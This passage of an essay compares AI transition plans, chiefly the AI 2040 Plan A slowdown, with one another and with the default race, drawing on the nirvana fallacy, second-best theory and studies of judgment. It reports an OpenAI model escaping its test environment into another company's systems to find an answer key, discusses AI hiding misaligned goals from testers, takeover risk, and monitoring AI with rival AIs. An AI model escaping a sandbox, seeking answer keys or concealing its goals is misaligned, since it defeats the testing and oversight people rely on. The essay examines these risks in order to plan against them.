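# Comparing whole AI transition plans with each other rather than with perfection

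## What is a whole AI transition plan?

A whole AI transition plan is a proposal for getting from today's AI to superintelligence safely, or for delaying superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. It states an end point and sets out who does what to get there, in what order and under what conditions. Several groups have written such plans. Each carries a serious risk of failure, so choosing between them means comparing them with each other and with what would happen without a plan.

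### Why anyone would want one

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies are openly trying to.

It could arrive suddenly, because AI research is itself intellectual work. A company whose AI can do that work can have it design the next AI, which then does the research faster, and so on. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they call the burst of progress it might produce an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the loop had already started in a small way, with AI writing huge amounts of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company had fully automated its research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an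 interview from July 2026, he gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and nobody can yet do it reliably. In an incident that came to light in July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, apparently to find the answer key. That goal was small, and Kokotajlo worries more about systems with goals that span years. Such a system might hide a misaligned goal until it no longer needs to, so developers could not find the fault by testing and then fix it.

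Building these systems takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers use compute for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for users. Planners care about compute because governments can control it more easily than algorithms, which can be sent across a border in seconds. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them (Alexander, 2026, *Introducing Plan A*), and most of the chips sit in data centres too big to hide.

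Finally, AI companies are racing each other, and the US is racing China. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that US companies led China by about six months. Good intentions at one company don't amount to a plan, because a developer that would rather go slowly has to worry about a rival that won't. A government considering restraints on its own companies has the same worry about the other government.

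### What makes a plan whole

A forecast can look much like a plan, but it predicts rather than recommends. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that gave their best guess about what would happen next. It ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is also a story, told year by year, but it is a recommendation. In it, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

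A plan's recommendations can be hard to separate from its predictions. In *AI 2040*, the US government makes the choices that the team recommends, and the team then predicts how everyone else would react. Many readers couldn't tell the recommendations from the predictions, and Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours that the team could have been clearer. His rule of thumb is that everything outside the main recommendations is a prediction, but some cases are still unclear. For example, the story's AI-funded dividend pays foreigners less than Americans, which the team expects but doesn't favour.

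A single policy is narrower than a whole plan. Chip tracking, export controls and whistleblower protection could each be a good idea under several plans, but none includes an account of where it leads. Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, suggests asking whether any politician who proposes a data centre ban or a job retraining programme has a vision of where it all ends up, and whether that vision is as good as Plan A. He reports that Kokotajlo meant Plan A as a minimum standard for others to beat.

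A company's safety framework is narrower in another way, because it covers only one developer's commitments about its own models. These typically specify which safeguards the developer will add once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. The framework doesn't cover what happens when a competitor has no such commitments, or when a government takes over the company.

A whole plan needs actors, a sequence, conditions, an end point and a response to failure. Plan A has all of these and shows why each one matters.

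The actors are the US and Chinese governments first, then the AI companies and chip makers they regulate, and later most other countries. Each country regulates its own industry while the others watch, and there is no global regulator.

Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about the sequence. In *AI 2040*, little of importance happens until the US and China make a deal in 2029. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because a country that has already accepted restrictions at home is more credible in negotiations, and partly because the intelligence explosion might start before the negotiations end.

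The main condition is verification, since neither government would take the other's word. This is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the plan would fail or need a redesign if it turned out to be false. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines workable ways to verify international AI agreements but expects technical and political barriers for some kinds of activity, with the most severe political barriers for mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons. Plan A mostly requires verifying large data centres, which is easier. Kokotajlo's reply to people who say the technology isn't ready is that inspectors could walk into the data centres today and check that the chips are cold and switched off. This would be very expensive because the chips would be serving no customers in the meantime.

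The end point is superintelligence around 2040, if researchers have solved alignment by then. If they haven't, the governments can go on waiting.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they believe it is safe, probably early on. The second most likely is that the deal collapses. Plan A has a detailed answer to the second problem, but its answer to the first is less developed. It relies on letting enough outsiders see the research that somebody spots the mistake.

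### The five courses in *AI 2040*

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election, and the winner has to choose a course. The team sketches five options. They wrote out only Plan A at length and gave each of the others a short scenario.

Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", is a race. With the government's help, the companies automate their research and go through the intelligence explosion at nearly full speed to beat China. They spend a small share of their resources on safety, at least 1%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements. AI research in this branch runs at five times its present pace in early 2030 and at ten thousand times by early 2031, when superintelligence arrives.

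Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the US is still racing but uses part of its lead to slow down and work on safety. The slowdown lasts only months because the lead is that short. The president first tries for a deal with China, but it fails because the US won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

Plan B adds an attempt to slow China down against its will, which lengthens the lead and leaves more of it for safety work. The methods range from very strict export controls to cyber sabotage and military strikes, so the obvious danger is war. In the team's version, the president also merges the major US labs into a single project under his control.

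Plan A is the verified slowdown. In the first year, companies declare their chips, inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres, and all new training stops. Research restarts under four principles once each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI compute.

- **Buy time.** Nobody lets AI automate AI research as fast as it can, and progress goes back to something like its historical pace.
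- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train models. Data centres that serve customers stay private, but builders limit the connections between their chips so that training there is hopelessly inefficient.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** With the methods public and the pace slower, companies in many countries catch up, and no single company or president commands all the best AI.
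- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the compute they have built since it began.

The last principle matters because a slowdown that lets data centres multiply could make a later race faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes research about three times faster, so a hundredfold build-up would make a resumed race roughly ten times faster than the one the deal had stopped. The team proposes putting each country's new data centres where its rival can reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Some versions also fit the data centres with switches that disable the chips. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

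In the mid-2030s the governments halt progress again, when AI is about as good as the top human experts in every field. The team thinks developers can still control AI at that level, even if it is misaligned, by confining it to secure data centres and having AIs from rival companies monitor it. Researchers then use this enormous AI workforce for alignment research, and regulators allow progress to superintelligence only afterwards.

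Under Plan S, "shut it all down", the US and China agree to halt frontier AI development worldwide for at least several years. People keep using existing models, while governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms. The team is sympathetic to this plan but recommends Plan A, mainly because they expect a halt to break down.

Hamamoto also reports Eli Lifland's estimates of how long the most dangerous period would last, from AI that can automate coding to AI capable of taking over. Lifland, one of the team, estimates about one year under Plan D, slightly more under Plan C, two or three years under Plan B and six under Plan A.

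The letters can be confusing because Ryan Greenblatt, another member of the team, had already used them for his own scheme, which labelled plans from A to E by how much political will there was. In Greenblatt (2025), the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work under Plan B, while under Plan D a small team inside a company works with whatever compute it can get.

### Why compare them

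Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team's estimates of the chance that governments do Plan A, or something like it, range from about 5% to 20%. He put the chance of total catastrophe if they do at about 15%, though he said other team members' estimates differ. Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 4% to 17% that Plan A both happens and avoids catastrophe.

The written supplement gives more pessimistic estimates. When Hamamoto read it in October 2026, it put the chance of adoption at 3% to 15%, and the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A at 70% to 81%. The implied 19% to 30% risk of takeover alone is hard to reconcile with a 15% risk of catastrophe overall. These are rough guesses and the exact values aren't reliable, but Plan A doesn't look safe under any of them.

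A plan with a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe should be judged against the risk under the other available courses. Rejecting it because it falls short of an unavailable ideal would be the nirvana fallacy. Kokotajlo thinks that under present race conditions humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most cooperative of his plans and 75% under the least. If his estimates are even roughly right, the differences in risk between plans are much larger than the difference between the best plan and perfection.

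According to the summary on the 80,000 Hours page, Kokotajlo believes that Plan A is like playing Russian roulette with everyone and that every alternative is worse. In the conversation, he is firm that Plans B, C and D are worse, but much less firm about Plan S.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, described his own first reaction to Plan A in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, collected. Too many unlikely things had to go right, and he had taken this to mean that the plan was unrealistic. Then he noticed the other explanation, that the problem is very hard and this was the best plan anyone had. (Tyler John replied that he'd had the same reaction and still wanted nimbler plans, which seems fair too.)

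Saying that one plan is better than another requires at least a baseline as well as a pair of percentages. Plan D is one of the options, but it is also roughly the baseline, meaning what would most probably happen if nobody adopted any of the others. That baseline can change over time. Soon after *AI 2040* came out, more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for governments to be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed. Kokotajlo took this as a step away from Plan D.

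The 15% figure assumes that somebody adopts the plan and the 5–20% figure doesn't, so a plan can do well on one and badly on the other. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Someone deciding where to spend the next year's effort might give more weight to the odds of adoption. Plan A's story also assumes an unusually wise American government, and a fair comparison would have to assume the same government for Plans B, C and S, or assume it for none of the four.

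Comparing plans also requires deciding what counts as failure. The team worries about loss of control, concentration of power, world war, mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists, in that order. Plan B might reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of world war, so two people who agreed on every probability could still rank it differently if they disagreed about which outcome is worse.

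People comparing AI transition plans may not share the same premise. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz takes Plan A seriously, but agrees that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan.

Kokotajlo has named two of the facts that would reverse his ranking of the plans. If he became convinced that international deals on AI could hold for decades, he would move towards Plan S. If he came to think that a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to cheat, he would want something faster than Plan A.

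## Why is it a mistake to reject a plan for falling short of perfection?

The nirvana fallacy gets its name from a 1960s dispute between two American economists about who should pay for research. One had found a fault in the way markets finance it, and the other replied that a fault in one arrangement is no reason to prefer another. People can make the same mistake about AI transition plans.

### The dispute over invention

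Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether competition leads firms to do the right amount of research. He treated an invention as information, which is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Sharing it costs almost nothing, so ideally everyone would use it for free, but then nobody would earn anything by discovering it. Research is also risky, and inventors can't fully insure themselves against failure because insurance would give them less reason to succeed.

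Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in research "as compared with an ideal". He wrote that the best allocation would require the government or some other agency outside the profit system to finance research.

Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected to Kenneth Arrow's inference from the market's faults that government should step in. Examining only the market can't show whether a government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach*, a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one of two skaters and gives the prize to the other, unseen.

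Demsetz called this the nirvana approach. An economist who uses it compares an existing arrangement with an ideal, finds a gap and concludes that it is inefficient. Under Demsetz's own "comparative institution approach", the economist compares real arrangements with each other and picks the one that copes best with the problem. He thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three fallacies.

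People commit the "grass is always greener" fallacy when they assume that an arrangement they haven't examined is free of the fault they found in another. For example, someone might reject Plan A because regulators could approve a dangerous AI, then favour a worldwide halt that requires the same regulators to catch every secret training run.

The fallacy of the free lunch is to forget that removing an imperfection has a cost. Arrow described an ideal economy with a market for every contingency, so that anyone could pass on any risk. A farmer, for example, could sell wheat for delivery only if the rains were good. Real economies have few such markets, which Arrow counted as a loss. Demsetz replied that setting them up might cost more than they were worth. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.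 His general rule, from another 1969 paper quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), is that an economy without any imperfections is efficient only if removing them costs nothing. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to demand perfect verification without considering what we would give up for it, when the surest method available today is to keep the chips switched off.

The "people could be different" fallacy is the mistake of blaming an arrangement for a problem that would disappear only if human nature changed. Insurance companies leave some risks uninsured because insured people take less care. A critic who calls this a market failure imagines customers who would be just as careful with insurance as without it. As the Fraser Institute recounts, Demsetz added that governments employ the same kind of people as firms do. Officials dislike risk too, and politicians, afraid of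 losing office, put off postal service improvements that might lead to layoffs.

Demsetz was a little hard on Arrow, who spent his last pages on the problems of government finance. Arrow asked how officials would decide how much to spend, admitted that paying contractors whatever their work costs leads to abuses, and reported a colleague's argument that governments tend to avoid risky inventions and centralise too much. Demsetz acknowledged these pages but complained that they hadn't made Arrow reconsider. Arrow's conclusion is also narrower than a policy recommendation, since it concerns what the best possible allocation would require, not what an actual government would achieve. But anyone using it to argue for more government funding would still have needed the comparison Demsetz asked for.

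### Where exactly the mistake lies

An ideal does no harm as a measuring stick. Suppose that perfection is worth 100, Plan X is worth 60 and Plan Y is worth 45. X falls short by 40 and Y by 55, so X is better by 15, which is also the difference between their values. If I is the value of the ideal, and x and y are the values of the two plans, then

(I − y) − (I − x) = x − y.

The ideal cancels out when we compare how far each plan falls short of it. Somebody with higher standards could set perfection at 1,000, and both plans would look dreadful, but X would still be better by 15. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Demsetz says that economists may use an ideal as a standard if they measure all the practical alternatives against it and choose the one with the smallest gap.

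Every plan falls short of perfection, so anyone who rejects plans for falling short has to reject them all. They are then left with the baseline, which is whatever happens without a plan, and they have chosen it without examining it. Suppose a government refused to adopt any plan with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. On Kokotajlo's estimates, it would have to reject Plan A and would be left with a race that he considers far more dangerous.

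People also go wrong when they measure one plan against perfection and another against the present. Suppose that perfection is worth 100, plan X is worth 60, plan Y is worth 45, and the present situation is worth 40. Someone who heard only that Y improves on the present by 5 and that X falls 40 short of perfection would probably choose Y, the worse plan. A critic of an AI treaty makes a similar mistake by objecting that China might cheat a little, and then crediting a race with keeping the US ahead. To compare the two, the critic would have to estimate how much damage the cheating would do and how the race would end.

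(With AI, the present situation isn't one of the options anyway. The companies will go on building more powerful systems unless somebody stops them, so the baseline has to be a forecast.)

Ingham and Wiens, in *Making fair comparisons in political theory*, describe a less obvious way of changing the yardstick. They separate an arrangement, A, from the context in which it operates, C, which includes things like people's motives and resources. The faulty inference then looks like this:

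⟨A, C⟩ is better than ⟨A′, C′⟩, therefore A is better than A′.

Comparing two plans in different contexts is invalid because the difference between the results might come entirely from the contexts. The main example of this mistake is a thought experiment by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who compared a camping trip on which everyone shares their things with one on which the campers own and trade them. He wanted his readers to prefer the sharing trip and, by extension, socialism. Another philosopher, Jason Brennan, objected that Cohen had put morally perfect people on the first trip and selfish ones on the second.

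To hold the context fixed across plans, Ingham and Wiens would keep people's basic motives the same but let their behaviour vary with the arrangement. Someone comparing AI plans can fairly assume that China would cheat less under a plan with inspections than under one without, because the inspections are part of the plan, but not that China's leaders want to cooperate under one plan and want to dominate under the other.

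A comparison can also be fair but irrelevant if it assumes the same unrealistic conditions for every plan. For example, assuming that an unusually wise US government would carry out every plan might not help someone advising the actual US government, because the plan that does best with wise officials may not do best with ordinary ones.

### Getting closer to the ideal can make things worse

When the ideal isn't available, the plan that looks most like it may not be the best choice. *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), discusses the argument that our society should remove race from admissions to prestigious universities because it would make no difference to them in a perfectly just society. The post's author doubts that this follows.

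The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general argument against this reasoning in 1956 and called it "the general theory of second best". An optimum usually has to meet several conditions. They proved that if one condition can't be met, the best remaining option may depart from all the others, even when those could still be met.

Suppose the ideal AI agreement has two safeguards: limits on the AI systems anyone may train, and inspections to check that everyone keeps to the limits.

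| Safeguards in place | Number of safeguards | Value | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits and inspections | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Inspections only | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Limits only | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Limits without inspections rank last because honest countries slow down while a country that cheats races ahead in secret. Inspections without limits are slightly better than nothing because each government at least knows what its rivals are doing.

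Now suppose that inspections turn out to be politically impossible. The best remaining option is to give up the limits as well, which is worth 4. If the government kept the limits because it assumed that half of the ideal must be better than none, it would end up with 2. If the limits were impossible instead, the government should keep the inspections. Counting safeguards measures only how closely a plan resembles the ideal, so it gives the wrong answer in the first case, though it gives the right one in the second. The shortfalls give the right ranking in every case because they measure how much less each plan is worth than the ideal.

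The original theory was about prices, and *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) explains it with a small economy. Producing one more pound of apples costs $3, one more pound of bananas $1 and one more coconut $1.50. Apples and bananas sell at cost, but a monopoly sells coconuts at $3. Shoppers therefore pay the same for a coconut as for a pound of apples, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound, so they buy too few coconuts.

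Taxing apples and bananas would add a second distortion, since their prices are correct, but it could cancel the first. If a tax doubled their prices, to $6 and $2, all three goods would sell at twice their cost, and shoppers would again face the right trade-offs between them. This assumes that the monopoly keeps its price at $3 and that people go on working as much as before.

Wiens thinks many philosophers have misread the theorem as an argument against having ideals. In his view, it applies only when some part of the ideal will remain unfulfilled, so people who expect to achieve the whole ideal eventually can keep aiming for it. But they can't assume that every step towards it is an improvement, so they have to work out what each step would cause and compare the results.

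Some economists doubt that the theorem matters much in practice. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when a government can achieve neither the ideal nor the true second best, it should usually satisfy the ideal conditions one by one wherever it can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected this because the effect of any one policy change depends on the context. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* goes further than Ng and dismisses the whole theory as a blackboard exercise that can't advance the analysis of public issues. This complaint has some merit, because the theorem shows only that a partial improvement might backfire, not which ones will. It rules out ranking AI plans by how many good safeguards they contain, but it doesn't provide another way to rank them.

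### Do planners need an ideal at all?

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people don't need an ideal to rank two options, just as they don't need to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. An ideal isn't enough to rank them either, because options can differ from it in more than one way. Somebody who likes red wine best might still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

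People comparing AI plans often disagree about what the world should eventually look like, but they can still agree that one plan is better than another. Someone who hopes for a civilisation run with the help of superintelligence and someone who hopes that nobody ever builds it could both prefer a verified slowdown to a race.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that Sen's climbers should be trying to reach the highest peak. A path that goes up today may lead only to the top of a foothill, so they need to know something about where the highest peak is. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), described the resulting trade-off. People who always make the nearest improvement can end up further from the best state they could have reached, but heading for the ideal may require making things worse on the way.

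Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, simulated this trade-off to estimate how large it might be. They made 5,000 maps, each a grid of 33 by 33 squares. Each square represented a possible society, and its height represented how good that society was. On each map they placed 250 "problem-solvers" and 250 "ideal-seekers" at random. A problem-solver moved to the highest of the eight neighbouring squares and stopped when none was higher than its own. An ideal-seeker moved to the highest of the three neighbouring squares closest to the map's highest peak.

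All of the ideal-seekers reached the highest peak, but only 35% of the problem-solvers did. The rest got stuck on lesser peaks, which were worth about 73% of the ideal on average. On maps with nine or more peaks, the problem-solvers' success rate fell to about 29%. But about 17% of the ideal-seekers' steps went downhill, and they spent about 12% of their journeys on squares worse than where they had started. On average over the whole journey, the two groups did almost equally well.

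In a second experiment, Hankins and colleagues scattered obstacles over the maps. The ideal-seekers still reached the top more often than the problem-solvers, but now they often failed, and even those that succeeded could suffer heavy losses on the way.

The model favors the ideal-seekers in ways that matter for AI. They always know where the highest peak is, and it never moves, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a world with superintelligence. A simulated walker who goes downhill can also climb up again, whereas a society that loses control of its AI systems might never get another chance. So the result supports Simmons's worry about foothills, but it doesn't support accepting a large risk now for the sake of a distant ideal.

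Much of this disagreement is about single steps, though, and a whole plan also includes where the steps lead. To compare two plans, people need some idea of where each one leads and what could happen on the way, but they don't need to know the best outcome imaginable. Simmons and Gaus are right that looking only at the next step is dangerous. For example, a slowdown that lets data centres multiply could lead to a race later. Someone comparing whole plans should notice this danger, because they would be considering what happens after the slowdown too.

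### Does comparison favour the status quo?

Demsetz's argument has been popular with people who want governments to leave markets alone. Cafe Hayek, a free-market economics blog, quotes it against economists who want the state to correct market failures, and calls their way of thinking unscientific and "normatively obnoxious". People may therefore suspect that the comparative approach is a way of defending whatever already exists. Only existing arrangements have a track record, so anyone who demands equally good evidence for new ones will nearly always reject them.

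Some of Demsetz's remarks do lean that way. He complained that economists who wanted to replace markets couldn't yet predict how the new government institutions would behave. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to almost any new institution.

Demsetz's admirers sometimes go further than he did. He only supposed, for the sake of argument, that Arrow's missing markets would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute treats their absence as a market success, on the grounds that markets eliminate whatever costs more than its value. This is the greener-grass fallacy in reverse, because it assumes the existing arrangement is better without examining the alternative.

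The method can support changing existing arrangements as well as keeping them, and Demsetz often used it to argue for change. He thought that abolishing legal monopolies would make people richer, because governments could abolish them and economists had a fair idea of how competition would work afterwards. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* mentions two existing arrangements he opposed, the US rules that kept new airlines out of the market and those that held back cable television. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, he conceded that an ideal government intervention might improve on the market, but he complained that Arrow hadn't shown that an actual one would.

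The status quo has less of an advantage than usual with AI. People know a lot about how AI companies behave today, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so Plan D, the default race, is as untested as a treaty between the US and China. Critics who ask for evidence that inspections would work should also ask for evidence that a company could keep control of AI systems it built in a hurry.

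### Choosing the least bad plan

Some people who work on AI safety put the case for comparison in three lines:

1. A plan is bad if it carries a significant risk of human extinction.
2. Every feasible plan carries such a risk.
3. So the task is to choose the least bad plan available.

The first premise is true if "bad" means that nobody should be happy with the plan, but false if it means that choosing the plan is a bad decision. A plan with a 10% risk of extinction is bad in the first sense, but choosing it isn't a bad decision if every alternative is worse. "Bad" must have the first meaning in this argument, because with the second, the two premises would imply that every possible choice is wrong, which doesn't help someone who has to choose.

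The second premise is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends heavily on which plans count as "feasible". The published estimates support it. Even Greenblatt's most cooperative scenario leaves a substantial risk of AI takeover, which would be a catastrophe even if it didn't cause extinction. However, the estimates cover only the handful of plans that people have written down, and someone could soon think of a safer one. People who expect superintelligence to be many decades away would reject the premise, because they think that doing nothing special is fairly safe for now.

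Plan S is the hardest case for the premise that every available plan carries substantial risk. If a worldwide halt held, the risk of extinction from new AI systems would be low for as long as it lasted. The premise holds only if the AI Futures Project is right that a halt would break down, or if no government would agree to one. Sorting plans into feasible and infeasible ones is also misleading, because the team's odds that governments will adopt something like Plan A are too low to count on but too high to ignore. A comparison can include such a plan and take those odds into account.

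The conclusion needs some further assumptions. Doing nothing has to be one of the options, because that is what people will get if they can't agree on a plan. The plans also have to be comparable, so somebody has to decide how much worse extinction is than, say, a world war. And even a plan that is clearly better than the others might not be good enough to adopt.

People also don't all have to back the same plan. A government can sign only one treaty, but some researchers can develop inspection methods for a slowdown while others improve the safety work a company would do in a race. If war between the US and China made a treaty impossible, the second group's work would still be useful.

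Looking for a better plan is also an option, and planners can weigh it like the others. Suppose the best available plan has a 15% risk of catastrophe. Six more months of work would reduce this to 10%, but the delay would add 2 percentage points. The total would be 12%, so the planners should keep working. If the delay added 6 points instead, the total would be 16%, and they should adopt the plan they have.

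## How can unfinished plans be judged fairly?

Some AI transition plans are much more finished than others. *AI 2040* follows Plan A year by year, while most other plans are abstract so that they can fit many possible futures. The day after publishing it, the AI Futures Project pointed out that nobody had publicly worked through any other plan in nearly as much depth. The other plans are hard to assess because nobody has explored their trade-offs in even one concrete future, and they are more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions.

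Comparing a detailed plan with a vague one can be unfair to either. Critics can attack only what somebody has written down, so the vague plan may look better because its gaps don't show. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, criticised Plan A for adding "dry tinder", his term for the extra compute that could speed up a race if the deal broke down. He could spot this because the team had described the build-up of compute. A plan that consisted only of "slow AI research down" might have the same flaw without anyone noticing.

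But detail also makes a story vivid, and people tend to overestimate how likely vivid stories are, so a detailed plan can get too much credit. Psychologists have studied both problems, though with students, job candidates and CD players rather than AI plans.

### What people do with missing information

*Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment* (Slovic and MacPhillamy, 1974) reports five experiments in which people compared pairs of students and judged how good their college grades would be. Each student had two scores. One measured the same thing for both students, such as English skills, and the other measured something different for each. For example, student A might have a score for quantitative aptitude and student B one for the need to achieve success.

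Participants gave a measure more weight when both students had a score on it. Warning them not to do this made no difference, and neither did showing them the correct answers and rewarding accuracy. The psychologists thought this happened because comparing two scores on the same measure takes less mental effort than comparing scores on different ones.

The effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose all the measures use the same scale and predict grades equally well:

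| Student | English | Other score | Correct total | Total if English counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 70 | 120 | 170 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 115 | 175 |

A is the better student, but someone who gives English double weight will choose B.

Suppose that two AI plans both give a date for superintelligence, but only one explains how inspections would work. Readers will probably pay too much attention to the dates and too little to the inspections. Work that only one team has done therefore tends to count for too little, though this doesn't always hurt the more detailed plan, since readers might overlook a flaw in the inspections as easily as a strength.

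The format can also matter when there are more than two options. Adding an option sometimes changes how people choose between the others, but this effect appears in some experiments and not in others. In two online experiments with 954 adults, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) traced part of the inconsistency to how comparable the options' features were (*Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*).

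### Judging one plan at a time

People also judge a plan differently when they see it alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and some saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries that the students were willing to pay:

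| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 difference in the top row could be chance, but the change between the rows was too big to be chance. The students knew what a good grade was, but they couldn't tell whether 10 programs was a lot until they saw that somebody else had written 70.

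Hsee made such a reversal disappear by telling people what range to expect. He asked 202 students to price two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the clearer one and $256 for the one that held more discs, while those who saw both offered $228 and $204. When he told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, they offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one or both.

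In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate an applicant by her score on an unfamiliar exam. When the students knew nothing about the range of scores, raising her score from 1,100 to 1,400 increased her average rating from 5.1 to only 5.8 out of 10. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, her average rating rose from 3.0 to 8.3.

Like an exam score, Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe under Plan A is hard to judge without others to compare it with. A reader who sees only Plan A can easily tell that a treaty with China would be hard to get, but not whether 15% is good or bad for an AI plan. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk provide a rough scale. They range from 7% to 75%, so 15% is near the low end.

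People might also judge a plan that involves a rival more harshly when they see it alone. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment about a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave them $500 each. When participants saw both, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, presumably because it gave them an extra $100. When they saw the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. People might react the same way to an AI treaty that made the US safer but helped China even more.

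Readers should therefore see plans side by side. But Slovic and MacPhillamy's participants were already comparing students side by side, so the plans also need to cover the same points.

### Why detailed stories seem too likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda to 142 students. She was bright and outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

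P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman found a similar mistake among 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the US would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although adding the invasion could only make the prediction less likely.

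People seem to make this mistake more often when one event helps to explain the other. In one experiment, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made the mistake. A scenario like *AI 2040* is a long chain of events that explain each other, so readers could easily find it too convincing. Tversky and Kahneman warned that a plan tends to seem more likely to succeed than to fail when each step is likely and each of the many ways it could fail is unlikely. They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible.

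By the conjunction rule, adding an event to a prediction can't make it more probable, but adding a safeguard to a plan can make the plan more likely to work, because the safeguard changes what people do. For example, two governments are less likely to sign a treaty and inspect each other's data centres than they are to sign a treaty at all. But a treaty with inspections may have a better chance of preventing a disaster than one without.

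A critic can also judge a plan too harshly by multiplying the odds of every event in its story. Plan A, for example, could succeed without the AI-funded dividend in *AI 2040*. The calculation should include only the conditions the plan needs. A vague plan has conditions too, even if they are unwritten.

### One chain or several routes

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, made a list of such conditions in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026). His example was the plan that Google published in April 2025 for preventing severe harm from its AI. It isn't a whole plan, but Dickens thought it the best that any frontier AI company had produced. He identified eight conditions:

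1. AI capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.
5. Google can align the AI it uses for alignment research, or can easily spot misalignment, or doesn't need that AI to be aligned.
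6. Google spends enough of its compute on alignment research when it could do something more profitable.
7. AI that is good enough to solve alignment doesn't itself threaten human survival.
8. AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

If each condition has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is

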